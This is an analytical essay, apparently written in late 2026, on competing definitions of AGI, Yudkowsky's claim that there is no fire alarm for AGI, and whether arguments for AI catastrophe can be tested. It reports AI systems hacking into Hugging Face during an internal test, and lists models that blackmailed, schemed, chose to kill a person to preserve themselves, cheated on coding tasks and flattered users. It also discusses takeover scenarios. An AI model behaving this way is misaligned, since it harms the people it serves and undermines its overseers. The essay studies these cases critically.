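People disagree about Astra partly because they treat AGI as a single threshold when they have at least two things in mind. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, who distinguishes how general a system is from how well it performs. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Because he thinks generality is what matters, he and Peter Norvig could write in 2023 that AGI already existed. Joscha Bach, another researcher Musser interviewed, wants a system that learns and reasons much better than people after reading far less than they do, so he thinks current models fall short.

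*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, had turned the same distinction into a scale. It rates general systems by how they compare with people on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

| Level | Performance on most of the tasks |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
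| Expert | At least as good as the top 10% of skilled adults |
| Virtuoso | At least as good as the top 1% of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

Morris and colleagues rated narrow systems on a parallel scale, with Deep Blue and AlphaGo at the "Virtuoso" level. They put the 2023 version of ChatGPT at the lowest level of general performance, "Emerging AGI", and wrote that no public system had yet reached the next level, "Competent AGI". They thought "Competent AGI" was closest to what many people had meant by AGI.

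The scale turns a yes-or-no dispute into one about degree. Brockman and Marcus could agree that Astra is general and argue only about its level. But the paper does not provide the set of tasks, so two raters can still place the same model at different levels. A company could also misuse the names by announcing that it had built AGI when it had reached only the lowest level.

*A Definition of AGI*, published in October 2025 by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, is more specific. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable they used a theory from psychology, the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, which divides human intelligence into broad abilities that psychologists have tested for decades. They chose ten domains, each worth 10% of the total:

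- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- vision
- hearing
- speed

GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. The mathematics score rose from 4 points to the full 10, and the score for on-the-spot reasoning rose from 0 to 7. Both models scored 0 for storing long-term memories, because they could not carry what they learned in one conversation into later ones.

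Other people might weight the domains differently, and equal weights can make the total misleading. A system with full marks in nine domains and none for storing memories would score 90%, although an employee who forgot everything overnight would be useless in most jobs. Hendrycks and colleagues point this out and warn that developers can hide the memory weakness by giving a model a very large amount of text to consult in each session.

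This warning is relevant to Astra, whose score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when it used OpenAI's memory software. Forrester, a technology consultancy, observes that Astra lost what it had learned about the games when each run ended. If Hendrycks and colleagues would still give Astra no points for storing memories, full marks for everything else would bring its score to at most 90%, well ahead of GPT-5 but not AGI by their definition.

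### Did Marcus switch criteria?

Marcus co-authored the ten-domain definition, but when he answered Huang, he referred to ten tasks he had written with Miles Brundage for a bet, at least eight of which an AGI should be able to do. Forrester accuses him of switching criteria, and of moving the goalposts towards superintelligence, because several of the tasks are beyond most people.

The accusation is partly fair. Marcus did not invent the tasks to exclude Astra, because they date from the end of 2024, before the ten-domain definition and well before Astra. But a critic with two published criteria can choose the one that a new model is more likely to fail, and so keeps some of the freedom that written criteria are supposed to remove. Marcus could have avoided the accusation by scoring Astra on both. The choice probably made no difference to his conclusion, given the 90% ceiling, but readers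 could not tell that from his reply.

Forrester deserves credit for publishing its own definition of AGI in August 2025, before announcing that AGI had arrived, but the first of the definition's four stages requires too little. The definition describes software that pursues goals "across domains" by learning skills, collaborating and building tools, but a system can reach the first stage by acting effectively in one domain under close supervision. That removes most of what "general" normally means. Forrester says that Astra is "just barely over the thresholds" for two of the three abilities and calls collaboration "the thin leg", but still declares the stage reached. It also says that this happened a year earlier than anybody had thought remotely possible, although its own forecast for the first stage was 2026 to 2030. Forrester sells the full report to clients, so it too gains from announcing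 that AGI is here.

### Disagreement near a vague boundary

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has explained such quarrels more charitably. People naturally argue more about a vague boundary as they get closer to it, and they need not be acting in bad faith. For example, people who have always used the word "night" slightly differently will disagree about whether it is night at dusk, but not at three in the morning.

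Suppose ten researchers each set a permanent threshold for AGI on the ten-domain test, the first at 50%, the next at 55%, and so on up to 95%. At GPT-4's score of 27%, all ten agree that AGI has not arrived. At GPT-5's 57%, two say that it has. At 72%, they would be split five against five, and an observer might conclude that half of them had raised their thresholds, though none had. They would all agree again only once a system scored 95%.

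This explains why different people disagree, but it does not excuse a person who changes his own threshold. Telling the two apart requires comparing what the same person wrote before and after a result. If Irving is right about most of the dispute, it should fade as systems pass more thresholds. If critics keep raising their standards, or companies keep lowering theirs, the dispute will continue however good the systems become.

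The history of the Microsoft clause fits Irving's explanation fairly well. In 2019, when AGI seemed far away, leaving it undefined mattered little to the companies. By 2025 Microsoft's stake was worth about $135 billion, a declaration of AGI seemed possible before the contract ended, and the companies had reason to dispute what the term meant. This explains the pressure to settle the clause, but not the reported $100 billion condition, which the companies had added two years earlier and which concerned how much investors would receive.

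## The claim that no event will raise a common alarm about AGI

In the 2017 essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that no event will convince everyone of the danger of AGI in time to act. People who disagree about whether Astra is AGI might still hope for such an event. Yudkowsky did not deny that there would be signs of AGI, but he thought that people would be able to argue about every one of them until AGI existed.

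### The smoke-filled room

Yudkowsky began with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Participants filled in questionnaires in a waiting room while smoke poured through a vent in the wall. According to a psychology textbook from Macmillan, some participants were alone, some sat with two other participants, and some sat with two actors who glanced at the smoke and carried on writing.

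| People in the room | How often someone reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One participant | 75% |
| Three participants | 38% (3 of 8 groups) |
| One participant and two calm actors | 10% |

The result for groups of three is worse than it looks, because each group had three people who could report the smoke. If all three had behaved as people did alone, the chance of nobody reporting it would have been 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or under 2%, so someone should have reported it in about 98% of groups. According to an online textbook from CNM, a college in New Mexico, people alone noticed the smoke after about 5 seconds, while the first person in a group took more than 20. That delay is too short to explain why most groups stayed until smoke filled the room.

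Yudkowsky's explanation is pluralistic ignorance, in which people have private doubts but each takes the others' behaviour as a sign that they have none. A worried participant tries to look calm to avoid seeming foolish, and glances at the others to see whether they are worried. The others are also trying to look calm, so everyone concludes that nothing is wrong.

He observed that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, because most alarms are false. In his view, people leave the building anyway because the alarm creates common knowledge, meaning that everyone hears it, knows that the others hear it, and knows that the others know this too. Standing up is the normal thing to do when an alarm rings, so no one has to rely on her own judgement in front of other people, as she would if she were reacting to smoke.

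Latané and Darley had another explanation for why bystanders don't act. As FORRT's *Bystander Effect* describes it, people in groups feel less responsible because they assume somebody else will step in. An alarm does less to solve this problem, since everyone in a building can hear it and still assume someone else has called the fire brigade.

### The argument in steps

Yudkowsky's argument can be set out as five premises and two conclusions.

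1. People in company underreact to ambiguous signs of danger because they are afraid of looking foolish.
2. They would react together if an event made it common knowledge that reacting was acceptable.
3. Shortly before a major invention, most experts cannot tell that it is near, and this includes some of the people who go on to make it.
4. Whenever a program does something impressive, people can plausibly say that the task was easier than anyone had thought.
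5. Leading researchers say they will believe AGI is near when they can see how to build it, when their own work stops feeling difficult, or when a program seems really smart to them. By then AGI will have arrived or almost arrived.
6. Therefore, no event short of a working AGI will make it common knowledge that AGI is near.
7. Therefore, anyone who waits for such an event before working on the dangers will start too late.

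The fourth premise gives a legitimate reason for the AI effect. Nobody knows in advance how much intelligence a task requires, so the first impressive tasks that programs manage will tend to be those that need much less intelligence than people had assumed. Yudkowsky thought Deep Blue had mainly shown that chess was such a task. AlphaGo impressed him more because its methods were more general, but he said that neither he nor anyone else knew whether a win at Go comes ten years before AGI. Finding out would require observing many civilisations as they develop AI.

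The advice to start now does not depend entirely on the rest of the argument. Yudkowsky borrowed the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example that if astronomers saw aliens on their way to land in thirty years, people would start preparing today. He also asked people who say the timing of AGI is too uncertain to act on to imagine that everyone shares their estimate and agrees it justifies preparing. If preparing now then feels much easier, something other than uncertainty about the date had been stopping them.

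### Inventors and panellists

To support the third premise, Yudkowsky pointed out that Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. However, Yudkowsky chose these cases because the experts were wrong in the direction he was warning about. Herbert Simon made the opposite mistake when he predicted that a computer would win the world chess championship within ten years. Together, such cases suggest that experts are bad at predicting when inventions will arrive, which is a weaker claim than that they usually fail to anticipate them.

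Yudkowsky also described a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive feat they were very confident nobody could achieve within two years. After a silence, two answered tentatively. One named a robot that puts away clean dishes without breaking them. The other said that no program would score 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, where the best recent result was between 50% and 60%. Yudkowsky concluded that their confidence about the distant future did not come from any model of progress, because someone who could use a model to rule out AGI for decades should easily be able to rule out something smaller for two years.

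The prediction about Winograd schemas narrowly came true. According to Yudkowsky, it had about a year left to run in 2017, and no program reached 80% until November 2019 in the results that Kocijan and colleagues collected. So at least one panellist correctly predicted something about the next two years when asked. But anyone who took the prediction as a sign that the problem would last for decades was badly wrong.

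### Grace's reply

Katja Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, agreed with about half of the essay but thought it misdescribed fire alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a fire alarm rang as well, and people sitting with actors still stayed in the room. In another filmed experiment, people who heard an alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do. Grace suggested that alarms mostly work by waking people, making an unbearable noise, and giving people a reason to leave that they can cite instead of their own fear. In schools and dormitories, the authorities also make people leave.

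Most of these effects come in degrees. Someone who worries about AI can cite a survey of researchers or a new model's abilities, and each makes the worry a little less embarrassing. Grace therefore doubts that people need one decisive moment. Concern about the ozone layer, genetic engineering and the climate grew as evidence accumulated and a few people risked looking foolish. She expects concern about AI to grow the same way, although she admits that the process may not be good enough.

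Grace is also unsure that fear of looking afraid explains the smoke experiment. Participants who stayed said they had not thought the smoke came from a fire. They blamed steam or the air conditioning, and two suggested a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. They may have been deceiving themselves, but they may also have reasonably taken their companions' calm as evidence that there was no danger. Grace notices the same paralysis in herself in situations that aren't frightening, such as when nobody else is dancing, which suggests a more general reluctance to stand out.

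Grace's most useful point is that people build fire alarms, deciding beforehand how much smoke will set one off and what everyone must do when it rings. Yudkowsky had looked for an event in AI that would be alarming by itself, but no such event exists for fires either. Grace suggested, not very seriously, sirens that would sound when GPT-7 appeared and stop only once the authorities had checked it. The danger thresholds that AI companies have since adopted are also an attempt to set the trigger and the response in advance.

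A commenter on *Beyond fire alarms*, the LessWrong version of Grace's essay, replied that the rarity of alarms is itself the problem. The commenter argued that without something to create common knowledge, people coordinate too late, as they did over COVID-19, the Challenger space shuttle and Chernobyl. These cases show that gradual escalation can fail, which Grace had already granted, but not that a clearer signal would have prevented the disasters.

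Yudkowsky expected people to remain about as uncertain as they were in 2017 until very near the end, while Grace expected evidence and concern to keep building up.

### What would refute the claim

Yudkowsky's wording makes the claim very hard to refute. He predicted that there would be no unmistakable sign that everyone knows and agrees on, so the prediction holds if even one person disagrees. He added that any general panic would be based on terrible reasoning and would match how close AGI was only by coincidence, so even a panic would not count against him. He also predicted that no agreed sign would come ten, five or two years before AGI, and nobody can check those intervals without knowing when AGI arrives.

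He was at least consistent. He said that the absence of an alarm does not show that AGI is far away, and he accepted that a public panic would not show that it is near.

A fair test also has to say which events count. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* distinguishes a fire alarm, which signals that AI has become highly capable, from a warning shot, which usually involves damage or misbehaviour. If a break-in by AI agents frightened everyone, a defender of the claim could call it a warning shot and say that the claim was untouched. The versions below avoid this by counting any event short of AGI. Each says that no such event will have a particular effect:

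- Within 60 days, two-thirds of a fixed panel of 100 AI researchers say that AGI is likely within ten years and that governments should restrict its development.
- Within a week, the four biggest AI laboratories publicly support slower development.
- Within 60 days, at least three leading developers stop training new frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones, for a month or more.
- Within a year, the US Congress passes a law that lets a regulator stop a company from training or releasing a dangerous model.

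Anyone writing these versions in December 2026 already knows that year's events and could choose thresholds to get the answer they want. Only future deadlines can provide a proper test.

### From the 2023 statement to September 2026

In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Yudkowsky had predicted that the heads of major research groups would still be publishing articles against such worries when AGI lacked only its last piece. AGI may not be that close yet, but the statement already made his prediction look doubtful. He also wrote that year, in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, that people outside the industry sometimes responded to the risk by saying that perhaps nobody should build AGI, which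 gave him "a tiny flash of hope". Still, the statement committed its signatories to nothing. No leading developer stopped training, and Congress passed no law of the kind described above in the following year.

In July 2026 OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test of their hacking ability. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* reports that experts immediately disagreed about what this meant. One asked what more evidence anyone could need. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected to calling the models "rogue", because OpenAI had given them the task and the access they used. The dispute fits Yudkowsky's view, since people disagreed about whether the same event was a warning. That month Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #179 Part 2*,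 subtitled "Hearing The Fire Alarm", described a new bill with sponsors from both parties that included an emergency shutdown power.

The public reaction came after 8 September, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate* reported that the post had more than 170 million views about a week later. Other researchers had resigned with similar warnings in 2024 and February 2026, with much less effect. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* noted that many current employees of AI companies agreed with Coxon, as if they had been holding back the same thoughts.

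This is close to what pluralistic ignorance predicts. Coxon offered no new evidence, and Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* complained that his claims had circulated for years. His post seems to have made people feel free to speak, which is what Yudkowsky said fire alarms do. But the trigger was a person who risked his reputation, as in Grace's account, and his post came after a summer of news about AI companies struggling to control their agents.

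The agreement was also far from complete. Hindustan Times' *America’s great AI freakout has begun* reports that readership of Wikipedia's article on the risk of extinction from AI rose more than tenfold, and that parents questioned a congressman about AI at his daughter's hockey game. But it also reports that belief in extinction remained a fringe view among industry experts, and that none of about a dozen chief executives at one event took the threat seriously. When a counsellor in Detroit sent friends an interview with Coxon, some agreed and others thought she was "the weird friend". If their response was typical, people still risked embarrassment by reacting.

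Four days after the resignation, Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", arguing that AI development should slow down enough for safety work to keep up. The four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

The government did not follow. Some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay a recess until lawmakers had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026), but the House began a seven-week recess anyway. At the end of September, the Associated Press reported that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI.

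### Developments since October

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) quotes him saying that no safety incident caused the delay, and notes that smaller research projects continued. He also called for binding legislation, including a limit on how fast AI may be used to improve AI. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's proposals, says that Google had released four frontier models since mid-October.

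The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. That figure doesn't show how many feared losing control of AI, because people also oppose data centres for other reasons. One bill already before Congress would ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and pause advanced AI development until there are federal rules. Also in November, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quoted a physicist who said there was "no risk superintelligence is coming". Such dissent is easy to find, and it keeps Yudkowsky's claim, as originally worded, from being refuted.

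The White House preferred a voluntary accord. On 3 December it announced that the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

### Which versions fail

| Version of the claim | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
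| No sign will convince everyone | Cannot fail in practice |
| No event will convince two-thirds of a fixed panel | Undecided without answers from before and after an event |
| No event will bring the four biggest laboratories to support a slowdown | Failed on 12 September 2026 |
| No event will lead three developers to stop training | Survived the break-in and the resignation |
| No event will lead Congress to pass a binding law | Survived the 2023 statement; open until July 2027 for the break-in and September 2027 for the resignation |

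A survey of the same hundred researchers every few months would be cheap and would show how much an event had changed their views. Open letters, such as the 2023 statement and the 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier", cannot replace the panel, because their signatories chose to sign and a letter does not record how many people read it and declined.

The version of the claim that failed was the easiest for the laboratories to disprove. They could support a slower pace without slowing down, and some of their leaders were more willing to do so if their rivals did too. They also did not have to say that AGI was near, so a defender of Yudkowsky's original claim could accept this failure and concede very little.

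The version about stopping training is more demanding, but its result depends on the details. Axios and the Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused some of its training in August and September, and Anthropic's delay followed. Even if both count, that is only two developers. If the version had required two, people could have argued about whether Anthropic was responding to an event, given Amodei's denial. The version is easier to judge if its rules consider only what stopped and when, not why.

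Reasons matter more for the law, because Congress might give a regulator the power to stop a model over hacking or job losses, which would be little evidence of alarm over AGI. The rules should therefore require the law to name loss of human control as a danger. If the rules covered Europe, they would also have to exclude laws already in progress. The European Union gave final approval to its AI Act within a year of the 2023 statement, but the European Commission had proposed it in 2021.

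Concern has grown in steps since 2017, which fits Grace's expectation better than Yudkowsky's, unless AGI is now very near. If Brockman and Huang are right that Astra is AGI, Yudkowsky's forecast held up well, because there was no agreed sign two years earlier and the public became alarmed five days after the model's release. If they are wrong, September 2026 is the best candidate so far for the common alarm he said would never happen.

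## Whether the case for AI catastrophe makes testable predictions

In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods will have goals that nobody chose and will kill everyone while pursuing them. Two months later, three founders of an AI company replied that the book's theory could not be tested against any existing system.

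### The charge

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) ask for a theory of AI training that also makes predictions about weaker systems. They admit it would be unreasonable to demand evidence from a hostile superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares's book relies on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection rewarded our ancestors for surviving and having children, yet it produced people who love ice cream, which would have been hard to predict. Yudkowsky and Soares expect equally unpredictable goals from gradient descent, the procedure that repeatedly adjusts a model's numbers to improve its results in training. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu object that the book's chapter on this contains a dialogue between two aliens and a story about an invented AI company, but almost no research on real models.

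Barnett and colleagues think that if the case for AI catastrophe were right, somebody should have caught AI systems plotting to kill everyone, since millions of people use them every day in situations that training never covered. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that friendly behaviour is weak evidence about a model's goals, because its makers trained it to act that way. Barnett and colleagues compare this reasoning to suspecting that a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office plans to poison everyone, which is possible but which nobody should believe without specific evidence.

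The essay also accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of explaining events only after they happen. It says they foresaw neither language models nor how easily companies would get such capable systems to behave well, and then maintained that their theory had always been compatible with both. Lakatos would have called a theory defended this way a degenerating research programme. But the essay does not quote the old predictions, so readers cannot tell whether Yudkowsky and Soares reinterpreted them or had been vague from the start.

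Matthew Barnett had made a similar complaint in 2024, after MIRI announced that it wanted major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. He wrote that MIRI's researchers rarely made new predictions about what would happen before the disaster, although several of them seemed to put its probability this century above 80% unless the world paused AI development. His own estimate was below 20%. He thought that anyone who understood AI well enough to justify such confidence should also be able to predict something that would happen sooner.

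Barnett and his co-authors have a financial interest in the matter, because their company, Mechanize, aims eventually to automate all valuable work in the economy. When a reader raised this in a discussion of their essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Barnett agreed that he stood to profit far more from his views than Yudkowsky did from his. He said he had been publishing his views since at least 2023, before he had any plan to start an AI company. Another reader pointed out that MIRI depends on donors who believe the danger is real. These interests are a reason to check what each side says about the other, but we can't judge from them whether the book's theory is testable.

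### What weak systems can show about strong ones

Yudkowsky and Soares divide the future into a period before AI can kill everyone and a period after. Engineers can test their safety methods only in the first period, but the methods have to work in the second. If this is right, we should expect today's models to behave well whether or not the theory is true. S.K., a LessWrong user responding to the essay, notes that no known model could take over or survive without people, so a model with that goal would gain nothing by trying.

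This is also the best answer to the cookie example. A colleague could poison the office on any day, so years of harmless baking are good evidence of her intentions. A model that could not succeed in causing a catastrophe has not had the same chance to show its intentions.

Barnett and colleagues reject the sharp division between AI systems that people can switch off and those that could conquer the world. They argue that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off like a tool, yet could not conquer the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle range, where they can resist control in some circumstances but not others. People would then notice problems and fix them, as they did with cars and planes. The book's online supplement answers a related objection with a story about captive dragons that turn on their owners once fully grown, no matter how slowly they grew.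 Barnett and colleagues reply that nobody has any data on dragons. That is a fair criticism, but there is also no data on how well fixes for weak AI systems will work on much stronger ones.

A system in the middle range might realise that it could not win yet, and so wait. But the theory would predict nothing about this period only if every system with bad goals waited. Some would probably misjudge their chances, and others would act on their goals without any long-term plan. The theory should therefore predict at least some visible trouble before a catastrophe, even if it can't be used to predict which system will cause it or when.

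Yudkowsky has also argued that endpoints can be easier to predict than the steps towards them, which Barnett called a cop-out. Defenders of the argument noted that nobody can predict the minute in which a radioactive atom with a one-minute half-life will decay, but its chance of surviving an hour is about one in a billion billion. Similarly, a beginner cannot predict the moves of Stockfish, a leading chess program, but can be sure of losing to it. Barnett answered that the chess analogy assumes what it needs to prove, including that humanity and AI are two players in a game that only one can win, and that the AI wants to win it.

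The example of the atom does not help the defenders much. Physicists are sure it will decay within the hour because they have observed many such atoms, and their theory also predicts that about half will decay in the first minute. Another critic made the same point about asteroids. An astronomer who knows that an asteroid will hit the earth can predict where it will appear in the sky before then, though perhaps not what colour it is. People who can predict an endpoint can usually predict something that happens before it, even if it isn't what their critics asked about.

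This is a good objection to high confidence in catastrophe, but not to concern about it. Barnett accepts that superintelligence could be dangerous but objects to the claim that it will almost certainly kill everyone. S.K. answers that even a 20% chance of genocide would be reason enough not to build it. That argument doesn't require predicting the intermediate steps, but someone who puts the risk above 80% should be able to explain where the extra confidence comes from.

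### Can an untestable warning be true?

In Yudkowsky's dialogue *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology*, the spokesperson for Ponzi Pyramid Incorporated guarantees that investors will get their money back in two years. A critic who suspects fraud admits he cannot say whether the company will collapse by then, because new investors might keep it going. The spokesperson calls the critic's theory unfalsifiable. The critic is right about the company even though the spokesperson's prediction is more testable.

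The dialogue shows that a warning can be true even if it does not predict when disaster will strike. But the critic could test his theory by asking to see the company's accounts, because a fraudulent company will not own investments that could pay the promised returns. The equivalent for AI would be to look inside a model and read its goals. According to S.K.'s summary of the book, current techniques for understanding models are far from good enough. If they improved, they might provide evidence that can't be obtained from a model's behaviour alone.

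Another defender of the book argued that a lack of proof should not lower anyone's belief in a claim unless the claim implies that proof would be easy to find. In the defender's view, someone who hears a bad argument for a strange idea should believe the idea about as much as before. A person who already found the idea unlikely can keep disbelieving it, but should give that earlier doubt as the reason.

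This is correct, and it applies equally to people who started out convinced. If the evidence is weak in both directions, the dispute depends on the starting estimates. Barnett bases his on the record of earlier technologies, none of which killed everyone. Pessimists often start from the fact that people came to dominate less intelligent species, and no experiment can show which comparison is better.

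Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, questioned the claim that the theory makes no predictions yet. MIRI seems to have become more pessimistic over the years, he argued, and if observations caused that change, the opposite observations should have made it less pessimistic, so the theory was testable. One person replied that people can also learn by reasoning, as mathematicians do. Another said they had become more worried because other researchers kept overlooking flaws in their own plans, and predicted that the field would still have no clear theory of how to align AI (give it the goals its makers intend).

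That prediction has held up so far, but it doesn't help decide between the two sides. Barnett and colleagues also say that OpenAI made its models more controllable by releasing them and patching problems as they appeared, without discovering any such solution.

### The symmetry argument

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, defended MIRI against Barnett by arguing that a theory is unfalsifiable only in comparison with a rival that makes the same predictions. He believes that a catastrophe at least comparable to extinction is more likely than not. An observation that two theories predict equally well has a likelihood ratio of 1 and favours neither. If the theory that AGI will kill everyone makes the same predictions as the opposite theory until it is too late, then neither has been tested, and it would be unfair to hold this against only one of them.

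Kokotajlo added that many people had once denied that AGI was coming, but conceded this when the evidence went against them and began to complain that the rest of MIRI's claim was unfalsifiable. He has a point about those people, but even if MIRI is right that AGI is coming, that does not show that it will kill anyone.

Martin Randall objected that opposite theories need not be equally falsifiable. He compared the belief that Jesus will return with the belief that he will not. If Jesus returned tomorrow, the second belief would be refuted, but if he did not, neither would be. Kokotajlo replied that anyone who expects Jesus to return must assign some probability to his returning tomorrow, so each day he does not is slight evidence against that belief. Randall thought he and Kokotajlo were defining "falsifiable" differently, and that Barnett had used the ordinary definition, which is close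 to Popper's.

Randall is right about the ordinary meaning of the word, and Kokotajlo is right about how evidence shifts probabilities. But a day on which an event doesn't happen counts against a belief only if the belief gave the event some chance of happening that day. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is a claim about what happens if someone builds a superintelligence, so years in which nobody has built one cannot count against that claim.

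The title's claim is still falsifiable in Popper's sense, because Yudkowsky and Soares would be wrong if someone built a superintelligence and people were alive and well decades later. The opposite claim, that superintelligence will be safe, could also be proven false, though perhaps nobody would survive to see it. Both tests require building a superintelligence, so neither claim can be falsified before people decide whether to build one.

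The symmetry argument is no excuse for avoiding predictions. Kokotajlo agreed that it is fair to ask whether someone looks for testable disagreements and offers to bet on them. He thought that MIRI did better at this than the average intellectual, but that he and Barnett both had more concrete forecasting records than Yudkowsky. Barnett said he would not call Kokotajlo's views unfalsifiable, because Kokotajlo had made many detailed predictions. Although they disagree about the danger, both accept that a pessimist can make testable forecasts.

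### Evidence that counts in only one direction

In their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares cite as evidence six kinds of behaviour in existing models that they say look "just like" what their theory of alien drives predicts.

| Behaviour cited | Where it happened |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 blackmailed, schemed, wrote computer worms and left itself messages | Safety tests |
| Several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves | An invented scenario built by Anthropic |
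| Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks | Ordinary programming work |
| Grok made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler" | Public use |
| ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update | Public use |
| Chatbots drove users to delusion, psychosis and suicide | Public use |

Would Yudkowsky and Soares have counted the absence of these behaviours against their theory? Suppose serious incidents like these were 90% likely by 2025 under their theory, and 30% likely under the rival theory that AI is easy to make nice. Someone who started with 50% confidence in their theory should raise it to 75% after seeing the incidents, but should have lowered it to 12.5% if there had been none.

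One critic on LessWrong was fairly sure that Yudkowsky and Soares would not have changed their minds if none of the examples had existed. Nobody can check this, but S.K. quotes a revealing remark by Yudkowsky about chatbots and psychosis. Yudkowsky thought there was a decent chance that companies would eventually control the problem with patches that "push the weirdness further from view". He deserves credit for saying so in advance, but if the problem disappears, he should count that as at least slight evidence for the companies' theory, which predicts it more strongly than his does.

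Barnett and colleagues argue that the list supports the opposite conclusion, because all six behaviours are human. They point out that Hitler was a real person. S.K. replies that almost no ordinary person would start playing MechaHitler after being told not to avoid politically incorrect claims, as Grok reportedly was. S.K. also mentions several chatbots' obsession with spirals, which nobody has explained well. And goals copied from people would not be reassuring in a superintelligence, since people have committed genocide.

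Neither side said beforehand what would count as alien. Language models learn from human writing, so almost anything they say or do will resemble something a person has said or done. If such a resemblance makes a behaviour human, no misbehaviour could support the theory of alien drives, whereas almost every failure would support it if any strange or harmful behaviour counted as alien.

Sceptics can also explain each incident by its circumstances. They can say that Anthropic's scenarios pushed the models towards blackmail or killing, that bad instructions caused Grok's outburst, and that a faulty update made ChatGPT flatter people. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Khlaaf objected to the word "rogue" on similar grounds. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that critics dismiss demonstrations of dangerous behaviour because they take place in "a toy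 environment", even though the researchers only meant to show that the behaviour was possible.

Each of these explanations could be right, but every model acts in some setting and on some instructions, so a sceptic who always blames one or the other will never accept any incident as evidence against their view. Anyone who would have cited good behaviour in a test as evidence of safety cannot dismiss the same test when the model behaves badly. Barnett and colleagues cite the friendliness of chatbots in daily use and the improvement in control from GPT-1 to GPT-5 as evidence for their view, so they should be willing to count serious failures against it, including the break-in at Hugging Face eight months after their essay.

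The sceptics' explanations also imply predictions. If instructions caused a behaviour, removing them should stop it. If patching works as well as Barnett and colleagues believe, a model trained not to blackmail anyone in known scenarios should also refrain in scenarios its developers have never seen. Yudkowsky's remark about patches suggests that the blackmail would return in some of those scenarios.

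An outside team could test whether safety training carries over to new situations, a question both sides of the debate treat as important. The team would write fifty scenarios, keep them secret, and run them on successive models from the same company. Before the test, each side would have to say how often it expected the newest model to misbehave. The result would not show what a superintelligence would do.

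### A forecast about the Mathematical Olympiad

Yudkowsky did record one disagreement before the outcome was known. In late 2021 he debated the pace of AI progress with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI. Christiano expected fairly continuous progress, with AI visibly transforming the economy before it became powerful enough to take over. Yudkowsky expected more sudden jumps. They struggled to find a near-term event on which their views clearly differed, but settled on whether, by 2025, an AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Christiano gave this a probability below 8%, and Yudkowsky more than 16%.

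In July 2025, Google DeepMind announced that the International Mathematical Olympiad's graders had given its model 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. OpenAI reported the same score for one of its models, but it had chosen the graders itself.

Yudkowsky was closer, but neither thought a gold medal likely. If we take their forecasts as exactly 8% and 16%, Christiano's Brier score is 0.85 and Yudkowsky's is 0.71 (lower is better). A forecast of 50%, which requires no knowledge of AI, would have scored 0.25.

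The result favours Yudkowsky by a likelihood ratio of about 2. Someone who had thought the two men equally likely to have the better view of AI progress should now think there is about a 67% chance that Yudkowsky does. If no AI had won gold, that probability should have fallen only from 50% to about 48%, because both men had expected that outcome. When Christiano recorded the forecasts, he said a gold medal would earn Yudkowsky only one bit of credit, which is equivalent to a ratio of 2.

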